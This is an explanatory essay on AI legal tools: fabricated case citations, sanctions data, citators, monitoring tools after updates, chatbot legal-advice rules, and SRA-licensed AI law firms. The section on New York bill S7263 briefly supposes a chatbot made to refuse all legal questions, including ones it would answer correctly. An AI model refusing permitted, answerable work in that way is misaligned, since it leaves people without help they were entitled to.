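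Penalties have become less common per case in Charlotin's database, although *Confronting the Hard Numbers Behind Lawyers, AI, and Phantom Precedents* (Langham, 2026) concludes from the same data that judges have run out of patience. In 2025, 97 of 524 US cases (19%) led to a monetary sanction, compared with 58 of 668 (9%) in 2026 up to July 27. Referrals to disciplinary bodies fell from 11% of cases to 3%. Lawyers' share of the cases barely changed, so a shift towards people without lawyers can't explain the drop. Some of the 2026 cases may still lead to penalties.

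Sanctions give lawyers a reason to check an AI tool's output, but they do little to fix a tool that has got worse, because they fall on the person who signed the document. The supplier may never learn that its update caused the error.

### Citation checkers and citators

A citation checker looks up each citation in a database of real cases. Lawyers also need a citator to spot overruled cases. The main American citators are Shepard's, from the research service Lexis, and KeyCite, from its competitor Westlaw.

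Legal databases can take in fabricated cases. In 2023, the judge in *Mata v. Avianca* attached one of ChatGPT's invented cases to his decision. Lexis and Westlaw both loaded the invented case's full text and added links that led to other fake cases, according to the UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026). Within days, they replaced the text with an image and added disclaimers. Both now put a warning on decisions that discuss suspected hallucinations. By June 5, 2026, Lexis had labelled 889 decisions and Westlaw 797, so at least one has probably missed some. Without such warnings, a research tool with retrieval could find a fake case quoted in a genuine judgment and present it as law.

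### One answer with four errors

Suppose a housing adviser in England asks an AI tool how a client can challenge a council's refusal to house them. The answer has four faults:

- It cites *El Gendi v Camden*, one of the invented cases in *Ayinde*. The citation number is real but belongs to a case about a charity's business rates.
- It says that a genuine judgment obliges the council to house the client during a review, when the judge held only that the council may do so.
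- It relies on a decision that a higher court has since overruled.
- It doesn't mention that the client has 21 days to request a review.

| Check | Invented case | Misdescribed case | Overruled case | Missing deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looking up the citation number | No | No | No | No |
| Looking up the number and the name | Yes | No | No | No |
| Reading the case | Yes | Yes | No | No |
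| Using a citator | Usually | No | Usually | No |
| Using a procedural checklist | No | No | No | Yes |

A checker can detect the fake by comparing the case names, but if it looks up only the number, it will find the business rates case and accept the citation. The UNC Law Library notes that Lexis and Westlaw have both occasionally linked a fake case to the real one with the same number.

The adviser has to read the second case to find that it uses "may", not "must". The barrister in *Ayinde* made the same mistake about the Housing Act itself, and a citation checker would have accepted that citation because the section is real. Reading the third case doesn't reveal that the higher court overruled it, because its text didn't change. A citator should, provided that its publisher has recorded the later decision. Replacing the publisher's editors with a language model would be risky, since the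 best models in the 2025 test on US Supreme Court opinions missed more than a quarter of overrulings.

Checking the citations will not reveal the missing deadline. The adviser needs a checklist for this type of case, or software that requires the date on the council's letter and calculates the last day for making a request. The adviser can confirm the right time limit in a collection of legislation that dates each version, but only after someone thinks to look for a time limit.

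### From checking answers to monitoring a tool

A lawyer who finds an error usually corrects it without reporting it. That protects the client, but the firm doesn't learn whether errors are becoming more common. Suppose 40 lawyers each check 25 AI answers a month, and an update doubles the rate of serious errors from 2% to 4%. On average, each lawyer goes from finding one error every two months to finding one a month, a change they could easily put down to chance. Across the firm, the monthly total rises from about 20 to about 40, which random variation would almost never produce. If the lawyers recorded errors in a shared log, the firm could detect the problem within a month.

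The log would work only if lawyers recorded the answers they checked as well as the errors. It would also miss errors that nobody noticed, including most omissions. A fixed set of test questions, rerun after every update and every relevant change in the law, could catch some of these errors.

Independent product tests help a firm decide which tool to buy, but they can't show whether a particular answer is right. Public tests repeated regularly would be most useful to small firms, which, like small hospitals, may see too few cases to detect a decline themselves.

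### People without a lawyer

If the client in the housing example had asked the chatbot directly, probably nobody would have made any of these checks. Florida's rule requires people who represent themselves to verify authorities, just as lawyers must, but many of them don't subscribe to a citator and don't know they need one.

US states generally allow only licensed lawyers to practise law, which includes advising people on how the law applies to their situation. How these rules apply to software is often unclear. England restricts only certain activities, such as conducting litigation and appearing in court. Anyone there can give legal advice without a licence, with exceptions such as immigration advice. A chatbot can therefore tell an English tenant how to respond to an eviction notice without any regulator's approval.

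A New York bill, S7263, would let people sue over substantive advice from a chatbot that would count as unauthorised practice if a human gave it. Users could claim their actual losses, and a notice that the chatbot isn't human would be no defence, according to Perkins Coie's *New York Bill Would Create Private Right of Action Against Chatbot Proprietors*. LegiScan's *NY S07263* (2025) shows that the bill went to the Senate Rules Committee on June 5, 2026, and was still pending there. New York's legislative session ended that week, according to MultiState's *New York Passes Sweeping AI Legislation Targeting Chatbots and Pricing*.

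Critics of the bill say it would cover far more than chatbots that pretend to be lawyers. *New York’s Bid to Ban AI Chatbot Legal Advice Has Serious Flaws* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) argues that courts would have to guess where lawful information ends and unauthorised practice begins. A cautious company might make its chatbot refuse all legal questions, including the many it would answer correctly.

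The right to sue is also a weak way to detect degradation, since people must first realise that the advice was wrong. The bill exempts developers that only license their technology to others, so a company could be liable for mistakes its chatbot makes after a developer's update. That would at least give the company a reason to demand notice of updates.

### AI law firms in England

Regulators can also license an AI service and hold named people responsible for it. In 2025, the Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA) authorised its first purely AI-based law firm, Garfield.Law, according to Legal Futures' *SRA authorises first AI-only law firm*. Garfield helps businesses recover debts of up to £10,000 through the small claims court.

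Approval took eight months. The SRA checked how the firm would review the quality of its work, protect confidential information and avoid conflicts of interest. Garfield can't propose case law, and the client must approve every step. Named solicitors are responsible for everything the system produces, and the firm must have insurance. The arrangements also included closer oversight of claims during the launch.

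When Garfield launched, its co-founder Philip Young tracked live claims and read every document the system generated. He planned to switch to checking a sample chosen by risk once the results were good enough. In April 2026, a lawyer was still checking documents written with a language model before they were sent, according to *Future of law* (Thomas, 2026). Young said the lawyers rarely had to change anything and that human review might soon be more of a risk than a benefit.

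Young may be right, since a reviewer can introduce errors into a good document. But few corrections could also be a sign of automation bias, which Garfield could test for by planting errors. The SRA's announcement mentions supervision and monitoring, but doesn't specify an error rate at which the firm would have to stop or require it to publish its results.

The ban on case law prevents Garfield from inventing precedents, but Garfield still depends on court rules, fees and time limits, which can change. Such changes are easier to handle because software that applies fixed rules controls the language model. An outdated time limit in that software would cause the same mistake in every affected claim, but engineers could find the mistake with one test case and correct it everywhere.

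LawFairy, an immigration service that the SRA authorised in February 2026, also relies on coded rules and refers questions of judgement to people. Sönke Lund, a lawyer quoted by Thomas, warns that such a system could miss an exception that applies to a person but isn't in its rules. Lund also doubts whether complaints procedures are ready for advice in which no individual lawyer exercised judgement.

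As of April 2026, no other jurisdiction had followed the SRA in authorising AI law firms, although Utah and Arizona had opened their markets to new kinds of legal service, some of them technology-based.

### Cheaper help and hidden losses

The case for these services is strong where the alternative is no help. Young got the idea for Garfield from a brother-in-law, a plumber who usually wrote off unpaid bills because pursuing them cost too much. The plumber told Legal Futures that many customers know this and use it to get free work. Paul Philip, then the SRA's chief executive, argued that the regulator must not shut out innovations when so many people and small businesses struggle to get legal help.

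Total benefits aren't the only consideration, as these invented figures show. Suppose 1,000 businesses are each owed £1,000, and a cheap service raises the number that recover their money from 100 to 400, a gain of £300,000. The service also sends 10 demands to people who no longer have to pay, and half of them pay anyway, losing £5,000 in total. If the law on time limits changes and the software isn't updated, the wrong demands could rise to 100 and the losses to £50,000.

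The service still does more good than harm by this measure, but the losses fall on people who never chose to use it. Those who believe a demand and pay it have no reason to complain. Monitoring therefore has to include the people who receive demands, for example by checking a sample of paid claims as well as disputed ones.

Licensing narrow AI legal services looks better than banning them or leaving them without oversight, because a solicitor is responsible and the firm can trace its mistakes. Licensing does not help people who ask a general chatbot instead.

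### Duties on makers

Garfield is unusual because the maker of the AI is also a regulated law firm, so a solicitor's duties apply to it directly. When a law firm instead buys a research tool from another company, the SRA holds the firm responsible for the work, and the firm has to negotiate with the supplier for information about errors and updates.

The EU's AI Act places direct duties on makers, but only for part of the legal field. It classes AI systems as high-risk if they are meant to help judges research and interpret facts and law or apply the law to a case, or if they are meant for similar use in alternative dispute resolution. As with high-risk medical AI, makers must monitor these systems after release and report serious incidents, including breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. The Act as adopted set these duties to start on August 2, 2026, but in November 2025 the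 European Commission proposed delaying them until December 2027 at the latest.

The Act's list of high-risk legal uses doesn't include research tools for lawyers or chatbots for the public. A maker's duty to monitor a tool that gives an outdated notice period can therefore depend on whether the maker intended it for judges or tenants. Chatbots must tell people that they are dealing with AI, but this doesn't show whether the advice is current.

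Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must separately report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. These reports, like those on medical devices, would probably miss a gradual rise in wrong answers. The Act also requires every member state to set up at least one sandbox where companies can test AI systems before release, but these tests can't reveal errors caused by later updates to the system or amendments to the law.

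US state legislators introduced nearly 100 bills on chatbots in 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026). By mid-September, California's governor had signed several bills on chatbots and independent audits, as Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026) report in *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills*. It is unclear whether any of these laws requires a chatbot's maker to measure the accuracy of its legal advice after release.
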